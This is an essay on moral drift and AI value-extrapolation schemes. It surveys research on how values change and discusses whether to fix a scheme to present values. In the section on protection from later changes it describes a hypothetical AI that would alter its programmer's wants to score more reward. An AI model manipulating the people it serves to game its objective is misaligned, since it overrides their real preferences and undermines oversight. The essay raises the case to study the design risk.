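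Values can spread like this without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 10% of people live in societies that revere kings, and the rest don't. If children adopt their parents' values and the first group grows 5% faster in each generation, it will make up 90% of the total after about 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years.

If respect for kings spread because it helped societies win wars, its spread gives us no reason to think kings deserve respect. The change would have had a clear direction, but it would still have been moral drift if the values involved were fundamental.

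Kasabov quotes Morris's view that "core concerns", such as treating people fairly and preventing harm, recur in some form in every culture. On this account, the Greek farmer cared about fairness but had a different idea of what was fair between husbands and wives. If he thought it fair to ride while his wife carried the sack because he believed that God had made women to serve men, or that she didn't mind carrying it, his idealised self might get off the donkey. But if he simply gave her comfort less weight than his own, more information might not change his mind.

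The evidence about early values is also limited. Ancient foragers left bones and tools but no record of what they valued. The foragers anthropologists have interviewed had usually met farmers and traders before. Most peasants couldn't write, so the surviving texts mainly record what the elite thought. Another review, The Humanist's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, suggests that people living under a king may have declared their loyalty because it was expedient. In that case, their values may have changed much less than their public statements did.

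Morris's critics also gave examples that don't fit his theory. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports that the classicist Richard Seaford considered democratic Athens too important to treat as a minor exception among farming societies. Morris argues that trading cities such as Athens and Venice drew extra energy from abroad. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, finds this unconvincing because it doesn't explain how importing spices made Venetians more egalitarian. He thinks trade itself encouraged such values by rewarding initiative and letting people rise in society. He also points out that Morris leaves out herding peoples, whose warriors conquered farming societies across Eurasia and ruled them by their own values.

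Competition between societies can only select values that some people already hold. Ranalli thinks that the wish to dominate others and the wish to resist domination both evolved in humans and keep reappearing everywhere. If he is right, farming favoured respect for rank and industry favoured the wish for equality, but neither created the value it favoured.

The best evidence for Morris's theory is that farming began independently in several parts of the world and led to steep hierarchies in most of them. The evidence about fossil fuels is weaker because industrial society began only once, in north-western Europe, so, as with abolition, we can't compare independent cases.

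Korsgaard (2015), in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply printed in Morris's book, objects on different grounds. She distinguishes the "positive values" that a society actually holds from the "real moral values" that people ought to hold. Even if farming societies needed to approve of slavery to survive, that would only explain why they held a positive value, and wouldn't show that slavery was right at the time. The Humanist reports that she also argues that moral progress is real. Ranalli makes a related criticism, that Morris confuses the kind of society that is likely to win with the kind we would want to live in. Ancient Rome, for example, lasted for centuries while keeping people as slaves.

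Korsgaard is surely right that explaining a value doesn't justify it. But a value-extrapolation scheme has to start from positive values, the values people actually hold, because those are the ones it can find. The effects of farming or industry on those values would carry over into the idealised values unless reflection removed them.

### Changing an answer without changing your mind

Some people give different answers when surveys ask them the same moral question twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens over a few days. They asked members of the public to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each description gave eight facts about the patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes.

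Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session and could attend up to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts in a different order so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choice harder.

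Changes like these needn't mean that anyone's values have changed. Suppose someone has a fixed view but misreports it 10% of the time because she is tired or misreads the question. If she answers twice, there is a 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% chance that exactly one answer is a mistake. If a survey asked people like her the same question twice, about 18% would appear to have switched sides.

If people's answers vary only because of random mistakes, they should differ as often after a day as after a year, but if their values are changing, the differences should build up. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to the eight facts in each session, and used the estimates to predict that person's choices between new pairs. Predictions from different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time apart). This suggests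 that some people's ways of deciding did change, though the effect was small.

The researchers then grouped people by how steady their answers and estimated weights were. The 147 people who were steady in both respects tended to rely more and more on the fact they considered most important. They may have discovered through practice what they really cared about, or got bored and taken a shortcut. Another 153 were unsteady in both, and the weights they gave the facts changed a lot from one session to the next. They might have been thinking about every case afresh, or choosing carelessly.

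Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. This matters in practice because developers often ask people for their moral preferences once and train an AI on the answers. In their study, the trained models' error rates were 5–16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest.

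The study lasted days rather than decades, and its participants were choosing between imaginary patients, without a doctor's training or responsibility. It provides little evidence about how values change over a lifetime. But it does show that even the starting point of an extrapolation can be uncertain. The view a scheme attributes to someone might differ slightly depending on whether they were asked about kidneys on Monday or Friday.

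### Do adults change their minds?

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey looked at longer periods in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They examined answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed several groups of people three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

They compared two theories. According to one, adults update their opinions when they learn something new and keep the new opinion until something else changes it. According to the other, people settle into an outlook early in life, and their answers vary around it for temporary reasons.

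The third interview helps to tell the theories apart. Suppose Ann rates a policy 3 out of 7 in her first interview and 5 in her second. If she has really changed her mind, we should expect about 5 in her third. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, both answers are equally good evidence of that view, so we should expect about 4. In a simplified form, the model is

expected third answer = *φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer,

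where *φ* is 1 if people update and 0.5 if they are settled. The full model also allows for the fact that people who give an extreme answer once often give a more ordinary one next time.

For most questions, the results were closer to the theory of settled outlooks. Much of the apparent change between interviews didn't last. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, and more common in public behaviour and opinions on prominent issues than in private attitudes. In a second paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley developed another way to separate lasting from temporary changes. They still held that adult opinions are mostly settled, but treated this as a matter of degree.

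Four years is quite short, so these studies could miss people who change slowly over several decades. They also measure how much adults change in ordinary life, where people seldom hear the best arguments for both sides of an issue, so an idealised person might change much more.

Even if adults rarely change their views, public opinion can move as older people die and younger people replace them. Suppose no adult changes their mind and 2% of the adult population is replaced every year. If 20% of those who die accept a practice and 60% of those who reach adulthood do, acceptance will rise by 0.02 × (60 − 20) = 0.8 percentage points a year, or 20 points in 25 years.

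Some changes have been too fast for generational replacement to explain. In Gallup's polls, support among Americans for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. In 2021 about 60% of Americans aged 55 or over supported it, and all of them had been at least 30 in 1996. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds.

Moral change that comes from one generation replacing another fits drift better than it fits persuasion. Adults who change their minds have held both views and may be able to say which fact or argument moved them. When one generation replaces another, usually nobody has held both views, because older people die without changing their minds and younger people may never have seriously considered the old view. Children also pick up their values along with their language, before they can judge arguments very well.

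But generational replacement doesn't prove that drift has occurred, because a good argument can also gain acceptance this way. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins not by convincing its opponents but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Young scientists had no reputation to protect and could judge the evidence with fewer prejudices. Planck probably exaggerated, since David Hull and two colleagues found in 1978 that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how readily British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published his theory.

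The same may be true of morality. A slave-owner's daughter who had no plantation to lose could have found the arguments against slavery easier to accept than her father did. But young people are also more likely to copy their friends, so they can adopt views because of fashion as well as argument. To tell which was the cause, researchers would have to find out what young people had heard, and whether they changed their views when someone rebutted the arguments.

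Sauer argues that moral progress happens in institutions rather than in people's minds, so surveys of individuals may not detect it. He also argues that the filters through which one generation passes its norms to the next are biased towards improvement. A law against child labour, for example, can protect children whose parents never thought about the issue. If he is right, a scheme that extrapolated each person's values separately could miss much of what a society had learned.

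The panel studies also make the choice of starting point more important. If most people's outlooks settle by early adulthood, a scheme that consults everyone alive will extrapolate views that formed at different times over about seventy years. The result could depend on how many old people are alive when the scheme runs, unless idealisation changes people's views far more than adult life usually does.

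### Do the better arguments win?

Moral changes that come from many small, unrelated causes should be hard to predict. Pontus Strimling and his colleagues tried to predict changes in moral opinion in *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change* (2019).

Psychologists have found that American liberals and conservatives both accept moral arguments about harm and fairness, but conservatives are more likely to accept arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. An argument from fairness can therefore persuade people on both sides, while an argument from purity will persuade few liberals. If people sometimes change their position after hearing an argument of a kind they accept, positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness should gradually gain ground among everyone.

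To test this, the researchers asked Americans which kinds of argument support each side of 74 moral issues, and compared the answers with 44 years of opinion polls. As they had predicted, positions that people connected more strongly with harm and fairness were more popular among liberals, and became more popular over time among both liberals and conservatives. The stronger the connection, the faster opinion moved. Supporters of gay rights, for example, could easily appeal to fairness, while their opponents relied more on purity and authority. This pattern seems surprising, because Mastroianni and Gilbert found that most Americans believe morality is getting worse.

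A simplified version of the model shows what persuasion of this sort can do. Suppose that every year 3% of the people who oppose a position come to support it, and 1% of its supporters come to oppose it. If *x* is the proportion of supporters, then

next year's *x* = *x* + 0.03(1 − *x*) − 0.01*x*.

Support stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 75%. The distance from 75% shrinks by 4% a year, whatever the starting level. A society that begins with 10% support will have about 67% after 50 years, and one that begins with 60% will have about 73%.

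This is a form of convergence. It happens because, unlike in the model of the two arguments about animals, an argument's persuasiveness here doesn't depend on how many people already accept its conclusion, and even committed people may change sides.

The percentages also depend on what people care about. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Well-off Americans mostly thought the acts were nobody else's business, while many poorer Brazilians thought someone should stop them. A society where most people cared strongly about purity could have different rates of persuasion, and so settle at a different level of support.

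Another reason for caution about the study by Strimling and colleagues is that they collected the ratings of the arguments after most of the changes had happened. People who grew up hearing that gay rights are a matter of fairness may connect the two more strongly because the campaign for gay rights succeeded. The best test would be to rate the arguments now and see which way opinion moves over the next few decades.

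The 74 issues may also amount to far fewer independent cases, since opinions on several questions about gay rights, for example, are likely to rise or fall together. Suppose a theory correctly predicts the direction of change on 55 of the 74 issues. If the issues are independent, the chance of doing that well by guessing is less than one in ten thousand. If they instead form ten groups, with the issues in each group moving together, and the theory is right about seven groups, the chance of guessing at least seven correctly is 17%.

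Something other than arguments, such as rising wealth, could have made people both more tolerant and fonder of arguments about harm. Even if arguments did cause the changes, bad arguments can persuade people. The study measured which arguments people connected with each position, not whether those arguments were sound.

Still, I think the results are evidence that recent moral change in America has not been a random walk. They also suggest that much of it was not a change in fundamental values. A conservative who comes to support gay rights because discrimination seems unfair may have cared about fairness all along. He might care about purity as much as before but think that fairness matters more in this case.

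These results are compatible with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most adults seem fairly settled in their views. Strimling's explanation depends on people responding to arguments, but only a small percentage has to change sides each year to produce a large change over several decades. Many of those who change could also be young people who are still deciding what they think.

### Rules that sixty societies share

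In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for values that don't seem to vary. They thought morality had developed to help people cooperate, and predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping your group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

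The researchers searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, from more than 600 sources. They found 962 passages that showed whether people considered one of these kinds of behaviour good or bad. In 961, people considered it good. The exception was on the Micronesian islands of Chuuk, where people could admire someone for openly stealing because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone, so even there they seem to have been admiring a form of bravery.

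The study didn't find evidence of all seven values in every society, but anthropologists don't write down everything, so a missing passage doesn't mean people lacked the value. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry searched descriptions of another 196 societies by computer for words connected with the same values. They again found most of the values in most of the societies.

If moral drift could lead anywhere, some of these societies should have come to condemn bravery or think it wrong to help their own children. The studies suggest that human nature, or the needs of living together, keep drift within limits. The studies don't measure change directly, because most of the descriptions cover a society at only one period. They also can't rule out that neighbouring societies learned their values from each other, although the researchers chose societies from different parts of the world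 to reduce this problem.

Societies can still disagree seriously within these limits. A society could approve of all seven kinds of behaviour and still keep slaves, if people thought of slaves as property and of masters as superiors. The studies show that people everywhere approve of helping their group, but not whom they include in it. The studies also don't show what people do when two of the values conflict, such as when a brother has stolen from a neighbour. Curry and his colleagues accept that societies may rank the values differently.

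Surveys suggest that some of these differences are growing. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that, on average, countries' values had moved further apart. Values about tolerance and self-expression had diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more alike.

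This is a problem for the view that people will reach the same values simply by living longer with more education and more contact with foreigners. But countries can move apart for a while even if they will eventually agree. For example, two countries might both start with 10% support for a position and eventually reach 75% under the persuasion model above. If the campaign begins 30 years later in the second country, the gap will grow from nothing to about 46 points during the delay, then shrink to about 13 points over the next 30 years. Researchers who stopped measuring after the first 30 years would see only divergence.

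Over the period of the surveys, Australians became less likely to say that children should learn obedience at home, while Pakistanis became more likely to say so. A late start can't explain trends in opposite directions. Idealised Australians and Pakistanis might still agree about how to bring up children, but these trends give us no reason to expect it.

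## Can a scheme avoid drift by being fixed to present values?

If Australians and Pakistanis keep moving in opposite directions on obedience, a scheme that follows people's latest values will have to keep changing. Its designers could prevent this by defining the standard by the dispositions people actually have on a chosen date.

### The king's foot

Suppose a kingdom defines a foot as the length of the king's foot today. If his foot swells next year, a seven-foot door will still be seven feet high, because the definition used his foot only once, to pick out a length. If the kingdom had defined a foot as the length of the king's foot on the day of measurement, the same door might be only six feet high while his foot was swollen.

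A value-extrapolation scheme can be unfixed or fixed to the people of a particular year. Let *A*(*t*) be everything that the people alive in year *t* would approve of after idealisation. In an unfixed scheme, an act is right in year *t* if it is in *A*(*t*). In a scheme fixed to 2026, an act is right in any year if it is in *A*(2026).

Suppose that in 2030 everyone takes a pill that makes them approve of cruelty for its own sake. The pill gives them no false beliefs and doesn't damage their reasoning. They know what it did and are glad they took it. Idealisation therefore has nothing to correct, and *A*(2031) includes cruelty.

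| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| What people say about cruelty | It is wrong | It is right |
| Unfixed scheme | Wrong | Right |
| Scheme fixed to 2026 | Wrong | Wrong |

Fixing people's dispositions is different from writing down their opinions. Most people in 2026 may be wrong about how much fish suffer. A list of their opinions would preserve that mistake, while *A*(2026) contains what they would approve of if they knew the truth.

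In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains the idea with arithmetic. If your brain automatically labelled every group of objects with its remainder after division by five, 17 pebbles would look "two-ish". The label is not attached to the pebbles themselves, but it is still true that they are two-ish. Yudkowsky thinks "right" works in the same way, with a vastly more complicated calculation that takes into account, among other things, whether the child survived, whether anyone else died, and whether people are happy and in control of their lives. The calculation also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them, so he can regard his present values as an approximation to better ones.

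If a pill made your brain divide by seven instead of five, it would get a remainder of three from the 17 pebbles, but dividing them by five would still leave two. Likewise, the cruelty pill makes people do a different calculation but doesn't change the result of the old one.

On this account, cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims. Our dispositions only explain why our word "right" refers to a calculation that takes victims into account. This answers the complaint that such theories make the wrongness of torture depend on whether we dislike it.

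### Protection from later changes

A designer has a practical reason to fix the standard, because an AI may otherwise gain by changing what people want. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considers an AI whose instruction is "Do what I want." Suppose its programmer mildly wants something that is hard to make, and the AI would score 20 points for supplying it. If the AI altered him so that he strongly wanted something easy to make, it could score 60, so it would have a reason to change him. An AI that aimed at what he wanted before it met him would gain nothing by changing him.

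Fixing a scheme to present values also protects it against slower changes. A commenter under *Whither Moral Progress?* suggested that technology has so far pushed moral opinion in roughly one direction, but future technology could push it in another. If someone invented perfect mind control, for example, slavery might come back. People in that society might sincerely approve of it, but their approval would not affect a scheme fixed to the values of 2026.

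If a scheme is fixed to present values, later generations can't correct it by changing their minds. In principle they shouldn't need to, because the idealised people of 2026 should already have learned anything important that people learn by 2080. But the extrapolation could contain mistakes that nobody would notice until they had lived with the results. Fixing the standard therefore makes sense only for someone who trusts the extrapolation more than they trust the next few generations.

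### Drift that has already happened

Suppose everyone had taken the pill in 1990, and by 2026 nobody wanted to reverse its effects. If designers then fixed the standard to present values, they would preserve cruel values even if someone later developed an antidote.

David Lewis raised a similar difficulty for his own theory of value. He imagined that we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. If "we" means us as we actually are, we can say that these things still wouldn't have been values. Lewis thought this reply made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it. If we had been like that, we would have fixed the word "value" to the dispositions we had then, and "seasickness is a value" would have been true when we said it.

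A king with bigger feet would likewise have given his country a bigger unit. The difference would be harmless, because builders can convert between units and make the same door. But people who fix their moral standards to different dispositions may build very different worlds, and no conversion would satisfy both sides.

Fixing a scheme to the values held on a particular date also leaves open how those values are extrapolated. Yudkowsky refers to the morality he would reach after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". If the order of the arguments affects where he ends up, the date alone doesn't determine what is right. He says that what counts as an argument is part of the calculation, which presumably rules out changing his values with a pill. It is less clear whether it rules out changing them through a stirring film or a month in a monastery.

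Designers also have to decide whose dispositions to use. Lewis raised this question about his own theory when he asked who "we" are. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes what can go wrong if people's dispositions don't converge. If a value has to produce the same response in everybody, there may be no values. If it only has to produce that response in some people, there may be a different set of values for each person or group. Both problems can arise even among people alive at the same time.

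### Couldn't the Athenians have done the same?

An Athenian philosopher in 400 BC could have used every step of this reasoning. If idealised Athenians would still have approved of slavery, then slavery is "right" in the sense he fixed, and an AI built to his specifications would still be enforcing it. He could even use the pill to explain our rejection of slavery, since the past 2,400 years might look to him like the same kind of change happening slowly.

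Several readers of *The Meaning of Right* made this objection. One said that the argument works just as well for a psychopath who greatly enjoys killing. Another, Allan, accepted that any act is definitely right or wrong according to "Morality_8472", but asked why we should choose that morality over "Morality_11283". Yudkowsky replied that Allan's question already contained the word "should". If that word doesn't refer to some morality, it is unclear what Allan was asking, and nobody can choose between moralities without already having one.

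This is a good reply for someone deciding what to do. You can't choose values without relying on some you already have, so you don't need to apologise for using them. But the Athenian could give the same reply. It shows that he and we are both entitled to start from our own values, and gives neither of us any reason to think our own are better.

Another argument against fixing a scheme to present values comes from history. If you believe that most past societies would have fixed something terrible, you need a reason to think ours is an exception, and it can't just be that our values look good to us. A defender can answer that we know only what past societies approved of, not what their idealised versions would have approved of. Perhaps the idealised Athenians would have freed their slaves. That would be reassuring, but it relies on idealised values converging across eras, which fixing was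 supposed to make unnecessary.

A related objection is that fixing a scheme to present values is parochial. Part of the answer is that designers have little choice. They can't interview people who haven't been born, and they can learn what the dead valued only from what they left behind. Present values may also include a wish not to be parochial. If people today would decide on reflection to give some weight to what people in other eras cared about, a scheme fixed to their dispositions would do so too, though how much weight it gave would still depend on how broad-minded people happened to be in 2026.

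### Could people from different centuries disagree?

Suppose a planter in 1800 says that slavery is right, and a reader in 2026 says that it is wrong. If each uses moral words that refer to the values of their own time, both statements could be true. They would not contradict each other, just as "It's raining here" said in Paris does not contradict "It isn't raining here" said in Cairo.

This seems wrong, because the planter and the reader do seem to disagree. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons gave a sharper example in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). They imagined two planets whose inhabitants use "right" to guide and criticise one another, although the word tracks the consequences of actions on one planet and something else on the other. Most of us would say that the two peoples have different beliefs about what is right, not that they are discussing different subjects.

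Smith (1989) observes that people who care about table manners don't usually think that someone who doesn't care about them has made a mistake. They tend to say "He isn't one of us" and avoid him. If "right" means something different in every century, we might lose the ability to say that slave-owners were mistaken, and be able to say only that they weren't like us.

One reply open to defenders is that the planter and the reader disagree in attitude, as the philosopher Charles Stevenson put it. The reader wants the slaves to go free, the planter wants to keep them, and they can't both have their way. This explains why they would argue and might fight, but not how either of them could be mistaken.

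The other reply is that the planter and the reader mean the same thing. Yudkowsky saw good reason to expect overlap between people with normal human brains, because they share most of their psychology. If so, the planter and the reader are both trying to work out the result of roughly the same calculation, and the planter has got it wrong. But then the scheme would avoid drift because of what humans have in common, and the date we choose would hardly matter. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that when other people say "right", they refer to their own calculations, which may differ from his.

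Yudkowsky accepts that people whose values don't overlap with ours needn't be mistaken about morality. He imagines three people who find a pie, one of whom is a psychopath and demands all of it. He says fairness means a third of the pie each, even if not everyone thinks that's fair. The psychopath then isn't mistaken about fairness, because he just wants the pie. This may be an acceptable thing to say about one psychopath, but it would be strange to say it about most of the people who lived before 1800.

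Smith's own theory avoids the problem because the convergence it requires would come from moral principles that are valid for every rational creature. His example is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, there is something to be said for doing so. The planter and the reader would then be talking about the same thing, whatever their dispositions. But if no such principles are valid, every claim that something is right is false unless we revise our idea of rightness. Smith was prepared to consider a revision, including a relativist one. Compared with fixing, his theory makes it easier for distant people to talk about the same thing but harder for moral claims to be true.

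### Goetz, Hagen and the choice of era

In 2015 Phil Goetz, who had earlier compared the two societies that swap moral values, argued with another writer, Hagen, about which era's values a scheme should extrapolate. Goetz held that a scheme fails if it gives different answers for different eras. Hagen replied with a model in which each era adds a lasting moral commitment to those it inherited, so later starting points are better by the standards of later eras.

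In a small version of Hagen's model, the first era cares only about courage, the second adds mercy, and the third adds equality. Suppose that extrapolation makes each era's commitments clearer and more consistent but doesn't create new ones. The first era's scheme would then promote courage, the second's courage and mercy, and the third's all three. People in the third era would judge their own scheme the best, since the others leave out something they care about. People in the first era might not mind a later scheme, because it would still promote courage.

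They would mind if the commitments competed with one another. Suppose a society has 12 units of effort to spend. The first era's scheme would devote all 12 to courage, while the third era's might devote 4 to each of its three commitments. By the first era's standards, starting the scheme in the third era would then lose two-thirds of what mattered.

Much also depends on the word "lasting". British gentlemen once felt bound to answer an insult with a challenge to a duel, and their descendants don't. If eras drop commitments as well as add them, the latest starting point will still look best to the people using it, but it will leave out some of what earlier people cared about.

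Another difficulty is knowing when to fix the scheme's values. If a fourth era adds a further commitment, people in that era will consider the third era's scheme incomplete and think its designers should have waited. People in a fifth era will think the same about the fourth. Designers in the third era can answer that they are judging by their own standards, but the Athenian could give the same answer.

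If idealised people in the first era would have discovered mercy for themselves, the schemes would give the same answers in the end, and Goetz would have what he wanted. If they wouldn't have discovered it even with every relevant fact and good argument, then the arrival of mercy was moral drift, though of a kind that later people welcome. Hagen's model explains why we would rather start from our own era than from an earlier one, but it doesn't give people in the earlier era a reason to agree.

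Goetz's demand may be too strict, though. If idealised people are guides to a single moral truth, contradictory answers from two eras show that at least one guide is wrong. But someone who fixes "right" to the values of a particular date expects different dates to give different answers, and both answers can be correct. Goetz's test refutes this view only if we assume that both eras' answers are about the same thing.

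### Could we test whether different eras converge?

TheOtherDave, commenting on cousin_it's post, wondered how anyone could tell a correct extrapolation from one with a subtle bug. In his example, an AI reports that people would, after enough thought, want to walk around with watermelons on their feet, and its makers have to decide whether to believe it.

Extrapolating from several eras would provide a partial check. If only the extrapolation from 2026 produced watermelons, we would suspect a fault in the data or a passing fashion. If the extrapolations from every century produced them, people might really want watermelons, or the method itself might be faulty.

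In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to model moral change by training language models on texts from past centuries. They worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would reinforce today's moral mistakes, so they wanted systems that learn how moral progress happens.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and laws. For each of the nine centuries covered, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, on that century's texts, which produced 18 models. They asked the models 5,104 questions and summarised the answers as 19 scores, which measured, for example, which moral rules a model's answers favour when rules conflict.

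Qiu and colleagues used the models to set three tasks for other AI systems. The first was to keep up with human values as they changed over the centuries, and the second was to predict those changes. In the third, the AI also influenced the simulated humans, because the researchers trained the human models on what the AI wrote.

Some systems learned the latest century's preferences, and others projected the trend forward. The simpler of the two kinds of projection did not come first in any comparison. In anticipating later values, with one standard training method, the systems that learned only the latest preferences scored 31.7, against 31.3 and 30.1 for the two kinds of projection. With another training method, the more elaborate projection won by 29.5 to 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the reversal suggests that the training method mattered at least as much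 as the forecasting method.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about convergence. The researchers measured progress by how close a system came to the values of later centuries. They made no assumption about which direction morality ought to take, but a system could score as well by predicting drift as by predicting learning. A century that adopted the cruelty pill would also count as an improvement on the one before.

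Another problem is that Llama 3 was trained on a huge amount of modern text before any sixteenth-century text. If its sixteenth-century and twenty-first-century versions give the same answer, the reason may be that both learned it from that modern text. Qiu and colleagues report signs that their models had a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The texts they used were also overwhelmingly in English.

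Models trained only on old texts avoid the first of these problems. In 2025 Hayk Grigorian released TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained from scratch on London texts from 1800 to 1875. The Ranke-4B project, announced later that year, trained larger models on texts written before cut-off dates such as 1913 and 1929. Models like these could allow a better experiment, though neither project set out to idealise anyone's values.

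Researchers could train one model on texts from before 1800 and another on texts from before 2000, give both the same information, and see whether their moral answers converge. Suppose 70% of the first model's answers defend slavery, compared with 5% of the second's. After both are given accurate accounts of the slave trade and of how freed people lived, the figures are 40% and 5%. The gap has shrunk from 65 points to 35, which would suggest that a good part of it rested on factual beliefs.

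The researchers would have to choose the reading carefully. If they gave the older model everything published since 1800, it would probably agree with the newer one, but only because they had turned it into a modern model. They would have to supply facts without the moral opinions of the people who recorded them, and vary the order to check whether it changes the answers. They would also need to give some models irrelevant reading of the same length, in case any further training makes the answers blander.

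If a gap remained, it could be a difference in fundamental values, or the older model might just be bad at drawing conclusions. A small model trained on descriptions of suffering may still produce defences of slavery because its texts contained many of them, while an intelligent plantation owner could have reconsidered the question. Agreement would also be ambiguous, because researchers usually train a model to answer questions with sample conversations, and using the same modern samples for both models may give them the same manners and some of the same moral views. Qiu and colleagues tried to choose samples without moral content, but they used GPT-4, another modern model, to select them.

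Such experiments could show which arguments people in an earlier era could have reached, for example if a model trained only on texts from before 1700 produced a good case against slavery without help. They would be much weaker evidence about what an idealised person from that era would want. The model learns from what people were willing to publish, and it has no experience of being hungry or watching a bear fight for its life. Its texts also leave out most people of the time, including nearly everyone who was enslaved.

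## Can a scheme be designed to tolerate drift?

Tying a scheme to people's current values protects it against later drift but preserves any drift that has already happened. Designers could instead accept that people's values depend partly on circumstances, and try to limit the harm from drift. They might let the AI act only where people's extrapolated values agree, ask people to approve each step of their own idealisation, compare many extrapolations, or leave the goal open so that it changes as people change.

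### Acting only where people agree

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already relies on agreement. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement before steering humanity into a particular future than before keeping humanity out of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thought that chance might not justify encouraging people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

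Relying on agreement works well against drift that pushes people in different directions. If idealised Australians and Pakistanis still disagree about whether children should learn obedience, the AI leaves the matter to parents, and neither group has to live by values the other happened to acquire.

A scheme that requires every culture's approval may let the AI do very little. Suppose a plan needs the approval of idealised people from ten cultures, and each culture has an independent 90% chance of approving. All ten will approve only 35% of the time. If each chance is 70%, that falls to less than 3%. Real cultures influence one another and share a human nature, so they should agree more often than this. But the AI can do less as drift moves people's values further apart.

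Doing nothing can also hurt people. If an AI in 1800 had found that idealised planters and idealised slaves disagreed about slavery, and had therefore not intervened, the slaves would have stayed enslaved. Requiring less agreement for the AI to prevent something than to bring something about doesn't clearly help, because we can describe abolition either as preventing slavery or as imposing a new way of life on planters.

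In the LessWrong post *Troubles with CEV Part1*, Caleiro compared our wishes to an onion and worried that if the AI peeled off every layer on which people differ, it might be left with only the wishes to eat, survive and reproduce. He thought these were most of what he had in common with al-Qaeda terrorists. A commenter replied that terrorists are often poor and illiterate, and would probably choose differently if they knew more. Another answered that terrorists tend to be richer and better educated than average. If so, ordinary schooling won't produce agreement, though idealisation should go far beyond that.

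The study of sixty societies suggests that people share more values than Caleiro feared, but those values wouldn't determine whose interests an AI should count.

If people disagree about so much, an AI could give each person their own extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because people who each control only their own share can't change the rules about how they affect one another, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also pointed out that a six-month-old baby may have no wish to grow into an adult human. An AI that followed only the baby's extrapolated wishes might turn it into something its parents would mourn.

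Acting where people's extrapolated values agree gives no protection against drift that everyone shares. If people everywhere have come to care too little about fish, their extrapolated values may all give fish too little weight too, and the scheme doesn't extrapolate the values of fish.

Yudkowsky began to doubt his rules while finishing the essay. If a procedure needs wide agreement before it acts, replacing it with a better one may need wide agreement too. He decided that the rules might suit a world people had already chosen to live in, but could make a flawed first version of CEV too hard to correct.

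### Approving one step at a time

Designers could divide idealisation into small steps. Before each step, the AI would show the person what they would be like afterwards, and go ahead only if the person approved. This handles sudden changes well, because the altruist could refuse to read the novel that turns its readers into egoists, and people could refuse the cruelty pill.

Gradual changes are harder to stop. Caleiro's "small accretions" objection draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is how closely a later person's psychology is connected with yours. This connection comes in degrees, and yours with the person you were in 2010 probably weakens a little each year. Caleiro suggested that small increases in intelligence might weaken it in the same way. Each version of you might keep most of what mattered in the one before, but the last might keep almost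 nothing of what mattered in you and so have no claim to speak for you.

Suppose a woman approves of any new version of herself that keeps at least 95% of her current values, and each step replaces 5% of them. If she never regains a lost value, the version after 14 steps will share just under half of her original values, and the version after 50 steps will share about 8%. Every version will approve of the next, but the original woman might be horrified by the last version.

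A commenter under Caleiro's post replied that not every psychological change takes away something that matters. Trying to reason out what we really want shows that we care about being rational, so we can hardly complain if the extrapolation makes us more rational. This is a good answer for steps that consist of learning. If the woman's fifty steps were all corrected mistakes, the last version may represent her better than she represents herself. But, as with Toby Ord's question about successive future selves, her approval of a step doesn't show whether it consists of learning.

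The obvious repair is to let the starting person veto the result as well. If the woman rejects any version that shares less than half her original values, the process will stop after 13 steps. This limits her learning as much as her drift. A planter with the same veto could stop his idealisation before it led to the conclusion that he must free his slaves.

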